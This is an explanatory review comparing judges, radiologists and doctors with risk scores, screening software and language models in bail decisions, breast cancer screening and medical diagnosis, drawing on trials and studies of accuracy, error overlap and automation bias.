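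These cases were similar only in the facts the county recorded. The researchers also looked for rulings that no good simple formula could reproduce, which made up 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. They read the hearing records for a sample of these rulings, and every one involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but the database lacked. Some of what looks like noise in court data therefore reflects information that an algorithm would not have.

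### Replacing judges only where they err

Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, developed a test for mistakes that no difference in aims or information could excuse. Under the test, a judge may dislike jailing people as much or as little as she wants, and she may know things that the records omit, but her decisions must be consistent. Suppose that half of the high-risk defendants she releases miss court, while at most 30% of the low-risk defendants she jails would have done so. She is then jailing people who are less likely to miss court than the high-risk defendants she releases, and no single view of how bad jail is can justify both decisions. The 30% limit comes from comparing her with more lenient judges, as in the earlier example.

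Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the city's 25 busiest judges, who had decided 243,118 of the cases. At least five of these judges (20%) made systematic mistakes about who would miss court. The share reached 32% when the researchers allowed a judge's aims to depend on the defendant's race and on whether the charge was a felony. It was at least 64% when they counted new arrests as well as missed court dates. Judges who passed may still have made mistakes the test could not detect.

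The judges who failed did not distinguish enough between low-risk and high-risk defendants. Each of them made their largest mistakes on defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk, and most of these mistakes involved Black defendants. The researchers found no systematic mistakes by any judge on defendants in the middle of the range.

This pattern affects how much an algorithm should take over. Rambachan and Ludwig simulated replacing all the decisions of the judges who failed the test with a statistical rule. The results depended on how much harm they assigned to jailing someone needlessly. The rule did better than the judges at most of the values they tried, but between 0.3 and 0.8 on their scale it did no better or did worse. These comparisons use the worst case consistent with the data, because it is uncertain how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

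By contrast, Rambachan's own paper, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise it, found a clear gain from replacing judges only where they made systematic mistakes. This is probably because judges' additional knowledge is most useful for defendants whose records indicate neither high nor low risk, and a rule that decides every case discards that knowledge.

The test can still count a judge's other aims as errors in predicting risk. If a judge is reluctant to jail married people, and married people in her court miss more hearings, she will appear to underestimate their risk because the data do not include marital status. New York reformed its bail system in 2019, so these results describe judges working under the old rules.

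### Judges who overrule a score

In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges have received risk scores since the mid-2000s and can overrule them for any reason. The city's algorithm adds points for factors such as earlier convictions and pending charges, then uses the totals to score each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommends detaining anyone with the top score for new arrests. It makes this recommendation in about 16% of cases. Between October 2016 and March 2020, judges released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

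To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they estimated how the 83% with the lowest risk scores would have behaved if released. Some of those people had been jailed, so they used data from other judges who had released nearly everyone with similar scores, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

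At equal release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than under the algorithm. About 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% would have done better overruling it at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, and their decisions were also fairer.

Both groups of judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and used the facts in the points table in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to warnings from court staff, such as a report that a defendant threatened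 a victim or witness. The weaker judges set cash bail more often, while the better judges more often ordered treatment or counselling.

The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, they became stricter with other defendants. Two work periods later, their release rate had fallen by about 12 percentage points, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The better judges did not react this way.

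The city's judges had little chance to learn anything beyond the written report. They generally decided before the hearing, which was held by video, lasted less than five minutes, and almost never included a prosecutor. Overrides might do better in courts like Harris County's, where magistrates hear from both sides before ruling.

The city also could not simply reserve the power to overrule for its best judges, because the estimates indicate what share of judges did better but are too imprecise to identify which ones. The better judges did not differ from the rest in experience or political affiliation, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

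### The trial in Dane County

The evidence discussed so far comes from court records, but in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court. They tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the most prominent risk scores in the United States. The PSA uses nine factors, nearly all about criminal history, to rate the risks that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Age is the only demographic factor. A second formula combines the ratings with local considerations, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release without a deposit.

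*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The judge saw the score in about half of the cases, chosen at random.

This design avoids much of the selective labels problem. Researchers can observe false negatives, because the released person misses court or commits a crime. They cannot observe false positives directly, but both halves of the trial should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released. If the judge releases two more of these people per 100 cases when the score is available, two fewer of them face cash bail. The researchers can therefore measure the change in false positives without knowing how many there are.

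Showing the judge the risk score produced no significant change in false positives, false negatives or total errors for any of the three outcomes. The score had little influence on the decisions. The judge agreed with its recommendation in 69.9% of cases without having seen it, and seeing it raised agreement to 75.5%. The share of defendants facing cash bail rose only from 25.2% to 25.6%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, which overstates its effect because the judge agreed with it about as often without seeing it.

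A small overall effect can hide changes for particular groups. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found suggestive evidence that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. This would widen an existing gap between the sexes. The analysis found no substantial effect on racial differences.

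A judge decided every case in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well the score alone would have done. Even so, following every recommendation would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge's decisions did, and significantly more errors overall when the outcome was new violent crime. A large language model, which they tested as another replacement, also did worse than the judge. These results come from interim data, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

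### Advice in sentencing and in the laboratory

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac estimated what would have happened if judges had always followed it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but slightly more people would have reoffended. The estimate is tentative because it assumes that people in prison would, if released, have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

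Judges often departed from the advice. They tended to be more lenient because of a defendant's age, marriage or employment, which may reflect legitimate aims of sentencing, but they also gave longer sentences to Black defendants. The score's influence weakened over the years, which counts against the worry that judges would develop automation bias, the tendency to accept an algorithm's output when other evidence should lead them to reject it.

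Laboratory experiments can compare people and algorithms on the same facts. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, participants with an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those without it, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the advice lowered false positive rates for both Black and white defendants but affected high-risk defendants of the two races differently. Such experiments leave out the police reports, statements and courtroom impressions that judges have to sort through, so they provide little evidence about whether judges would gain as much from advice.

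Evidence from real courts is weak but mildly favourable to risk scores. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending after courts adopted them. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

### Race and the choice of outcome

Differences in risk do not fully explain why New York's judges released white defendants more often than Black ones. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used the random assignment of judges to estimate each group's average risk, and attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions. In simulations, the algorithm of Kleinberg and colleagues could achieve its gains while also reducing racial disparities.

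An algorithm can also make such disparities worse if its data are biased. Records of new arrests depend on where police patrol and whom they stop as well as on who commits crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) found in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that data behind COMPAS, a commercial risk score, were racially biased and that models of the same type increased the bias. If arrests are a distorted measure of crime, an algorithm can appear more accurate than a judge partly because it predicts the distortion better.

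Missed court dates are a safer outcome to use because they depend less on policing. The main New York result is based on them, and Angelova and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they ignored new arrests. Even a fair score may not lead to fair decisions if judges overrule it unevenly. Hell Gate reports that a Data Collaborative for Justice study found that New York judges were more likely to ignore recommendations to release Black defendants.

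### Why a custom model won and a deployed score lost

Kleinberg and colleagues' model outperformed New York's judges in simulation, while the PSA did worse than the judge in Dane County. The New York model's much greater sophistication is probably not the main reason for the difference. The mid-Atlantic city's points table also did better than most of its judges, and Angelova and colleagues found that it predicted misconduct among released defendants about as well as boosted trees like those used for New York. The city had developed the table on its own defendants and updated it several times. That may matter more than complexity, because bail records contain only a few useful predictors, such as age and criminal history, so a complex model has few hidden patterns to find.

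The studies also involved different judges. The New York and mid-Atlantic results are averages over many judges of varying skill, whereas the trial covered a single county. A score that outperforms most judges could still do worse than the judges in that county.

The largest difference is probably the cut-off. In the New York and mid-Atlantic studies, researchers capped the number of people jailed under the algorithm at the number the judges jailed, so the comparison measured whether the algorithm or the judges ranked defendants better. In Dane County, researchers used the recommendations unchanged, which were for cash bail in about 36% of cases. The judge set cash bail in about 25% of cases when working without the recommendations.

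A gap that wide can by itself determine whether the judge or the score makes fewer errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 defendants would commit a new violent crime, which is about the rate in the trial. A score that recommended cash bail for 360 people, including all 50 of these, would make 310 errors, all false positives. A judge who set cash bail for 250 people and missed all 50 would make 300 errors. She would make fewer errors even though she failed to identify a single violent defendant, because the total counts an unnecessary demand for cash the same as a violent crime.

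The trial therefore gives the county good reason not to apply the recommendations automatically, but it doesn't show whether the judge or the score better identifies risky defendants. A fairer test would raise the cut-off until the score recommended cash bail for 25% of defendants, then compare the errors again. The county could do this without changing the points, because only the second formula depends on its tolerance for risk.

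## Breast screening: replacing one of several checks

A single judge usually decides bail, but in most European breast screening programmes at least two specialists examine each mammogram (breast X-ray). An algorithm can therefore replace one of these checks while people still do the others. The effect on patients depends on how often the algorithm and the remaining specialists make the same mistakes, and on how those specialists use its output.

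Breast screening usually uses double reading, in which two specialists examine the same images separately and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. A discussion called arbitration or consensus then settles the doubtful cases. In Germany, if either reader finds something suspicious, they meet with at least one head radiologist, and the group recalls the woman only if the finding still looks suspicious, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes. Norway's programme usually also discusses scans that both readers have flagged, which helps keep recalls low, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*.

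This is layered checking, in which a later check can catch what an earlier one missed. The second reader catches cancers that the first overlooked. Arbitration removes false alarms, but it can also dismiss a cancer that a reader has already found.

### What a second check adds

Suppose two readers each miss a share *m* of cancers. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a given cancer with probability *m*². Two readers who each miss 20% would together miss 4%.

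In practice some cancers are hard for everyone to see, so readers tend to miss the same ones. The correlation *r* measures this overlap, from 0 for unrelated misses to 1 for readers who miss exactly the same cancers. To include it, score each reader 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the share that both miss. The average of a product equals the product of the averages, here *m*², plus the covariance. The covariance is *r* times the two standard deviations, each of which is √(*m*(1 − *m*)). Therefore:

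share missed by both = *m*² + *r*·*m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, the two readers together miss 12% of cancers (0.04 + 0.08), three times as many as if their errors were independent. Their errors can be this strongly correlated even if they never talk to each other. If a third of cancers are subtle, and each reader misses 60% of those and none of the others, each misses 20% overall. Both miss 36% of the subtle cancers, which is 12% of all cancers.

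For two checks with different miss rates, the formula becomes *m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)). A less accurate reader can be the better second check if its misses are less correlated with the first reader's. For example, a program that misses 30% of cancers, but whose misses are unrelated to the radiologist's, would leave 6% undetected. A second radiologist who misses only 20%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, would leave 12%.

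A second reader also adds false alarms. If each reader flags a share *f* of healthy women and the clinic recalls anyone whom either reader flags, it recalls a share *f* + (1 − *r*)·*f*(1 − *f*) of healthy women, where *r* now measures how far the false alarms overlap. With *f* = 0.05 and no overlap, that share rises from 5% to 9.75%. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews a simulation from Munich that applied this rule to one radiologist and a program. Together they recalled 25.45% of women, compared with 13.36% for two human readers, and found no additional cancers. The simulation had no consensus step, so 25.45% is the highest possible figure, and the centre saw many difficult cases.

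How often readers miss the same cancers is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the cancers that every check missed. In the German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists and a commercial program, Transpara, separately examined the scans of 15,356 women. They found 115 cancers in total. The average radiologist found 88 and two radiologists together found 105, which implies a correlation between their misses of about 0.18. However, double reading in the German programme has found only about 70% of cancers in the past. If that held here, about 150 women had cancer, and the correlation rises to about 0.5. This calculation is rough, but it shows that counting only known cancers can make checks look more independent than they are.

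One radiologist and Transpara together would have found 110 or 111 of the 115 cancers, slightly more than two radiologists, though the difference could be due to chance. The two pairs would also have missed different cancers. Transpara found 13 of the 14 lobular cancers, while the average radiologist found only half. But it missed 4 of the 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 2 for the average radiologist. The invasive cancers that only Transpara found were all of a less aggressive type. A hospital that replaced one radiologist with Transpara could therefore find more cancers but miss more of the dangerous ones.

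### The Swedish trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of such software in a screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or reading supported by Transpara. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

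Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 7 without seeing any marks from the software, as Sossavi and colleagues describe. One radiologist read scans scored 8 or 9 with suspicious areas marked, and two radiologists read scans scored 10, also with the marks. The radiologists recalled women in the riskiest 1% unless they saw an obvious false alarm.

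A radiologist therefore still read every scan, but most scans had one reader instead of two. If a tenth of scans score 10, radiologists do 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. The actual reduction was 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The group with software had 82 interval cancers (1.55 per 1,000 women), and the other group had 93 (1.76 per 1,000).

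Gommers and colleagues designed MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. The interval cancer rate with software was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The software passed because 1.18 is just below 1.20. But the interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial did not establish that software reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the range as 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the women in the trial but may not hold for screening in general. The group with software also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer aggressive ones (43 against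 59), but Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively.

The evidence is stronger for sensitivity, which here means the percentage of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. It was 80.5% with software and 73.8% without it. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with software and 5.0 without it. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%, so most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the software did not cause more false alarms.

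On these estimates, screening with software found about seven additional cancers for each interval cancer it prevented. Most of the additional cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have made the woman ill, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Two years of follow-up cannot show how many are of each kind, and the trial did not measure deaths.

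In a much larger German evaluation of 463,094 women, radiologists also found more cancers with software (6.7 per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it). However, the radiologists chose when to use it, and Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, warn that radiologists who used the software may differ from those who did not. The Swedish trial avoids this problem because it assigned women to software-supported screening at random.

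### Software as the second reader in the NHS

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested a more direct replacement. A Google program took the place of the second reader, and people still did the arbitration. The researchers used old scans of 50,000 women from two London screening centres in the National Health Service (NHS), most of them from 2016, so they already knew who later developed cancer. They could analyse only 45,602 of the women, mainly because the program cannot handle some scans, such as those of women with breast implants.

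The researchers compared the original two readers with the original first reader paired with the program. One centre arbitrated only when the two readers disagreed, while the other arbitrated whenever either reader flagged a scan. The researchers kept these rules and had pairs drawn from 22 trained readers arbitrate all 8,732 cases afresh. Earlier studies had mostly simulated arbitration, which cannot show how people respond to a program's flags.

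Warren and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the scan, including those nobody noticed at the time. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages, and those for women without cancer are rounded.

| Group | Women | Two people: flagged | Two people: recalled after arbitration | Person and program: flagged | Person and program: recalled after arbitration |
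|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at this screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancer | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancer found at the next screening | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| No cancer | 44,879 | 3,900 | 1,570 | 5,300 | 1,440 |

Before arbitration, the person and the program together flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, about twice as many as two people did. After arbitration, their share fell to 8.8%, close to the 5.9% for two people. Arbitration also raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. The program could have helped doctors find many cancers earlier, but most of that potential benefit was lost when the panels reviewed its flags.

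The final results for the two arrangements were very similar. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the program and 48.0% without it, and the difference could be due to chance. Both figures are low because they include cancers that appeared up to three years later. Specificity was 96.8% with the program and 96.5% without it. The program passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of five percentage points for each measure. This margin was generous for specificity, since a five-point drop would have meant recalling about 2,200 more healthy women. Warren and colleagues accept that they could have set a stricter margin, but the results were well within the one they used.

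The table also shows that arbitration is noisy. All 352 women in the first row had originally been recalled, since that was how doctors found their cancers. When new pairs of arbitrators reviewed the same scans and the same two human opinions, they dismissed 26 of these cancers. They may have been less careful because no patient's treatment depended on their decisions, but part of the difference is probably ordinary variation between pairs.

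Replacing the second reader halved the number of human readings, from 91,204 to 45,602, but increased arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 22% at the other. Readings fell by 46% when the count included women whose scans the program could not handle, who would still need two human readers. Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time would fall by 40% if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, but applying that assumption directly to the counts gives a reduction of about a third. The time saving would disappear only if each arbitration took as long as 25 readings.

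### What the panels saved and lost

The panels overruled the program on 2,307 (74%) of the 3,124 healthy women it flagged. They also overruled it on 93 flagged women who did have cancer, or about one for every 25 false alarms removed. Of these 93 cancers, 13 had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screening.

The panels dismissed only about 4% of the cancers that both the program and the original readers had found. They dismissed 80 of the roughly 105 flagged cancers that came to light later, or 76%. This was nearly the same share as for false alarms, so the panels' decisions did almost nothing to separate these women from healthy women. The program did separate them to some extent, since it flagged about 28% of the later cancers but only 7% of the healthy women.

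Removing arbitration would still be a poor solution. Without it, the person and the program would have found 117 more cancers but recalled about 3,850 more healthy women, or 33 for each additional cancer. With arbitration, they recalled about four healthy women for each cancer found. A hospital might accept more false alarms to find cancers earlier, but few would accept this many.

The panels often had good reason to overrule a correct flag. Radiologists outside the study had marked where the cancer was, or later appeared, for 84 of the 93 women. For 36 of these women, the program had marked the wrong part of the breast. The readers saw nothing suspicious there, although further tests might have found the cancer elsewhere. For 24 women the program marked only the cancer, and for 20 it marked both the cancer and healthy areas. The other four women had more than one cancer, and the program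 found only one.

The readers, unlike the program, could also compare a scan with the woman's previous one, and a spot that has not changed in three years is less worrying. About 75% of the 93 women had earlier scans, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with the program. Some readers may have relied too heavily on the lack of visible change.

The program drew boxes around suspicious areas but gave readers no confidence score and no reason for the mark. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the program, and 12 said it was unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications, which are small calcium deposits. About 93% of the cases sent to arbitration involved healthy women, so readers had good reason to doubt any single flag.

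Warren and colleagues suggest showing confidence scores, letting the program use earlier scans and giving readers feedback on which flags turned out to be right. Their study tested none of these changes. A better explanation would help most in the 44 cases where the program had correctly marked every cancer the woman had, but it could not justify a mark in the wrong place. Another option is to recall women automatically when the program's confidence score is very high. MASAI went partway towards this by making recall the default for the riskiest 1%.

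Google built the program, set the cut-off for each centre using 10,000 earlier cases from that centre, and trained the readers with a 10-minute video and 100 practice cases. Google employees were also among the authors, although a public body, the National Institute for Health and Care Research, funded the work. The researchers left the women used to set the cut-offs out of the test, and a supplier would do similar tuning and training before real use. The results therefore show how well the program works with its maker's help, and an independent team would need to test it without that help. The paper does report the most disappointing result for Google, which was that the program did not lead to earlier detection once people had arbitrated.

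### Accuracy in other programmes

Good results in Sweden or London do not guarantee good results elsewhere. Ciurescu and colleagues combined 14 studies of software reading on its own, covering about 1.2 million examinations. The average AUC was 0.890, but they estimate that the AUC in a new programme could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.731, which is clearly worse than the average radiologist, to 0.960, which is nearly perfect.

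Part of this variation arises because the studies tested many different programs. On one set of Swedish scans, the best of three commercial programs had an AUC of 0.956 and the middle one 0.922. Neither the year of publication nor whether researchers had added extra cancers to the sample explained any of the variation. European studies had higher scores than those from most other regions, but they also differed in software, patients and how screening was organised, so geography may not be the cause.

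Radiologists' accuracy also varies. In a Western Australian study the software had an AUC of 0.83 and the radiologists 0.93, while in a Korean study the software had 0.80 and the radiologists 0.74. The software in the Korean study was slightly less accurate than the one in the Australian study, but it outperformed the radiologists it was compared with. A programme therefore needs to test both the software and its own readers on its own patients.

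At the cut-offs chosen in nine studies, the software found 73.3% of cancers on average and had a specificity of 92.4%. Ciurescu and colleagues consider this performance similar to that of a single human reader but well below that of double reading with arbitration. The studies set their cut-offs in different ways, so the average combines programs that differed widely in how readily they flagged a possible cancer.

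The make of the scanner may also affect accuracy. Only 0.9% of the images used to train Google's program came from Siemens machines, which make up 16% of the machines in the NHS. Among 35 women with cancer whose scans came from Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with the program than with two people. That group is too small to prove a problem, but hospitals with Siemens machines have reason to test the program before relying on it.

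### Scans that no radiologist reads

The main studies replaced some human readings but kept people involved in every case. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, software as the only initial reader found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04) and led to about half as many recalls. But a panel of people still reviewed the scans the software flagged, so the study does not show what would happen if software also made the final decision.

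A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot went further and let software clear low-risk scans without a radiologist reading them. Radiologists read about a third of the scans, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Their workload fell by 63.6%, and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, according to the abstract published by cancer.fr. Recalls rose by 14.8%, which failed the study's non-inferiority test. With digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image from several X-rays, detection and recalls stayed about the same.

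These results show that partial automation can find more cancers overall, but not how many it misses among the scans that nobody reads. This is a version of the selective labels problem in bail. If the software wrongly clears a woman, no radiologist sees her scan to catch the error, and the cancer appears in the records only when she develops symptoms or returns for another screening. Researchers therefore need to count interval cancers among women whose scans went unread and check whether those cancers include aggressive types, such as the triple-negative cancers that Transpara missed in Germany.

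Full automation would also make it harder to notice when the software gets worse. Warren and colleagues cite a case in which an upgrade to X-ray equipment changed how a program performed. If radiologists still read the same scans, a sudden rise in disagreements can reveal such a change within weeks. A fully automated screening service could have people read a random sample of the cleared scans, but fewer than 1% of women screened have cancer, so the sample would have to be large to detect a rise in missed cancers.

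In November 2026 the NHS began recruiting for EDITH, the largest trial so far, which will include about 660,000 women at some 30 centres, according to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*. On different clinic days, each centre will use standard double reading, software that looks for cancers after a specialist has read the scan, or software that sorts scans by risk beforehand. The centres will use different programs, so the trial may show whether the benefits depend on the software. A specialist will still look at every scan, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, so EDITH can show whether one human reader is enough, but not whether fully automated screening is safe.

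## Medical diagnosis: doctors and language models

A radiologist reading a mammogram answers one question about one set of images, but a doctor seeing a patient with chest pain must decide what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order before choosing among many possible diseases. Researchers have tested software for this wider task since the 1950s. Language models suit it better than most earlier programs because they can read a patient's history as ordinary text and reply with a list of diagnoses. Studies now compare doctors alone, models alone, and doctors using models.

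### An early trial of all three arrangements

For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues recruited 50 American doctors at the end of 2023, about half of them still in training. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, along with their usual reference works and search engines. The others had the same resources but no language model. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

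For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Two graders scored each answer without knowing which group it came from. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. The estimated gain was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 4 to a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

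These scores cover the whole written argument, and the final diagnosis earned at most two points per case, although UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?*, a press release from one of the hospitals involved, calls them "diagnostic accuracy". GPT-4 can fill in every box within seconds, while a doctor with ten minutes per case may write little in some of them. On the final diagnosis alone, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better answer (confidence interval 0.7 to 2.8), so the trial cannot show whether the model helped them find the right disease.

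GPT-4's score when working alone comes from six cases, each answered three times. It scored 16 points higher than doctors working without it, but the confidence interval runs from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, but the doctors received no training. Of the 50 doctors, 14 had used such a chatbot once or never. Doctors may have asked poor questions or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

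Doctors using a language model sometimes do about as well as the model alone. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a later trial in which 92 doctors worked on five cases about patient management rather than diagnosis. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2), though each case took about two minutes longer. The median score was 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for doctors using it and 34% for doctors without it.

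Doctors can also accept too much of what a language model tells them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors on skin conditions without telling them beforehand that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The doctors' accuracy improved overall, but they also showed automation bias by relying on the model when it was mistaken.

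### Reasoning models on harder cases

Newer systems called reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested one of the first, OpenAI's o1-preview. It scored 97% on the six cases from the 2024 trial. That was 20 points higher than the doctors without a model, but with so few cases the confidence interval just included zero. On the five management cases it scored 86%, about twice GPT-4's score. The doctors' scores came from the earlier trial, which may have graded answers slightly differently. The blogger allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, argues that the gap in these cases cannot be cleanly attributed to a better model.

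Brodeur and colleagues also tested the model on 143 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as teaching puzzles. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78% of cases, and its first choice was right in 52%. Two of the researchers judged the answers. The model may have seen some of these cases in training, but it did not do significantly better on the older ones (79.8%) than on those published after its training data ended (73.5%).

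Microsoft made such puzzles more like a consultation. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes 304 cases from the same journal in which the doctor or program starts with little information, asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates existing language models to act as a panel of specialists. In the 2025 preprint, Microsoft claimed that the system was four times as accurate as experienced doctors. By October 2026, it claimed more than twice the accuracy of general physicians, according to Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026). Such a ratio can fall because the doctors did better, even if the system did no worse. The study has now passed peer review, but the consultations were still simulated, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft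 Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

The strongest comparison of a model alone with doctors alone used records from a Boston emergency department. Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the text of real patients' records as they stood at three stages, from arrival to admission. Two senior doctors gave second opinions on the same patients. Two other doctors then judged all the lists of diagnoses. For about 84% of the lists, these judges could not tell whether the writer was a person or a model.

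In the version published in *Science* in April 2026, the model gave the exact or a very close diagnosis on arrival in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the two doctors, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. The model's lead shrank as more information became available. In the preprint, which counted 79 cases, the model was right in 52 cases on arrival, compared with 43 for the better doctor. By admission, the model was right in 63 and the better doctor in 60.

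The score depends on whether the right diagnosis appears anywhere on the list, so a longer list has a better chance of scoring well. Other tests of models' lists have been less favourable. Epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026) reports an evaluation in which 21 language models did relatively well at naming the final diagnosis but consistently struggled to list the plausible alternatives.

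### What written cases leave out

Every diagnostic puzzle in a medical journal involves a disease that someone considered notable enough to publish. A test made of such cases can measure how often a model misses a disease, but not how often it raises a false alarm, because the test includes no healthy or mildly ill patients. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 patients with a cough have a rare lung disease, and a model flags it in 80% of them and in 5% of the others. The model would score 80% on published cases of the disease, but in a clinic it would also lead to unnecessary tests for 4,995 people.

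Whoever writes up a case also chooses which facts to include, often knowing the answer. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians had selected and summarised the information in their cases, which removes much of the work of interviewing a patient. The emergency study avoids part of this problem by using unedited records, but hospital staff had still questioned and examined the patients and written down what they found. "Model alone" in that study therefore means a model reading records written by nurses and doctors, so the results do not show how a hospital would do without them.

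The model also worked only from text, without images, sounds or a view of the patient. Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the study, doubted that it would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital (KIOS, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors*, 2026).

Finally, nobody suffers if an answer to a written case is wrong. With a real patient, doctors might take more care, ask a colleague, or wait a day to see how the illness develops. They can also treat somebody safely without knowing the exact disease. Brodeur and colleagues accept that emergency decisions are often about who needs treatment first and where the patient should go next. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, similarly objected that the model had given second opinions, not made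 decisions in real time.

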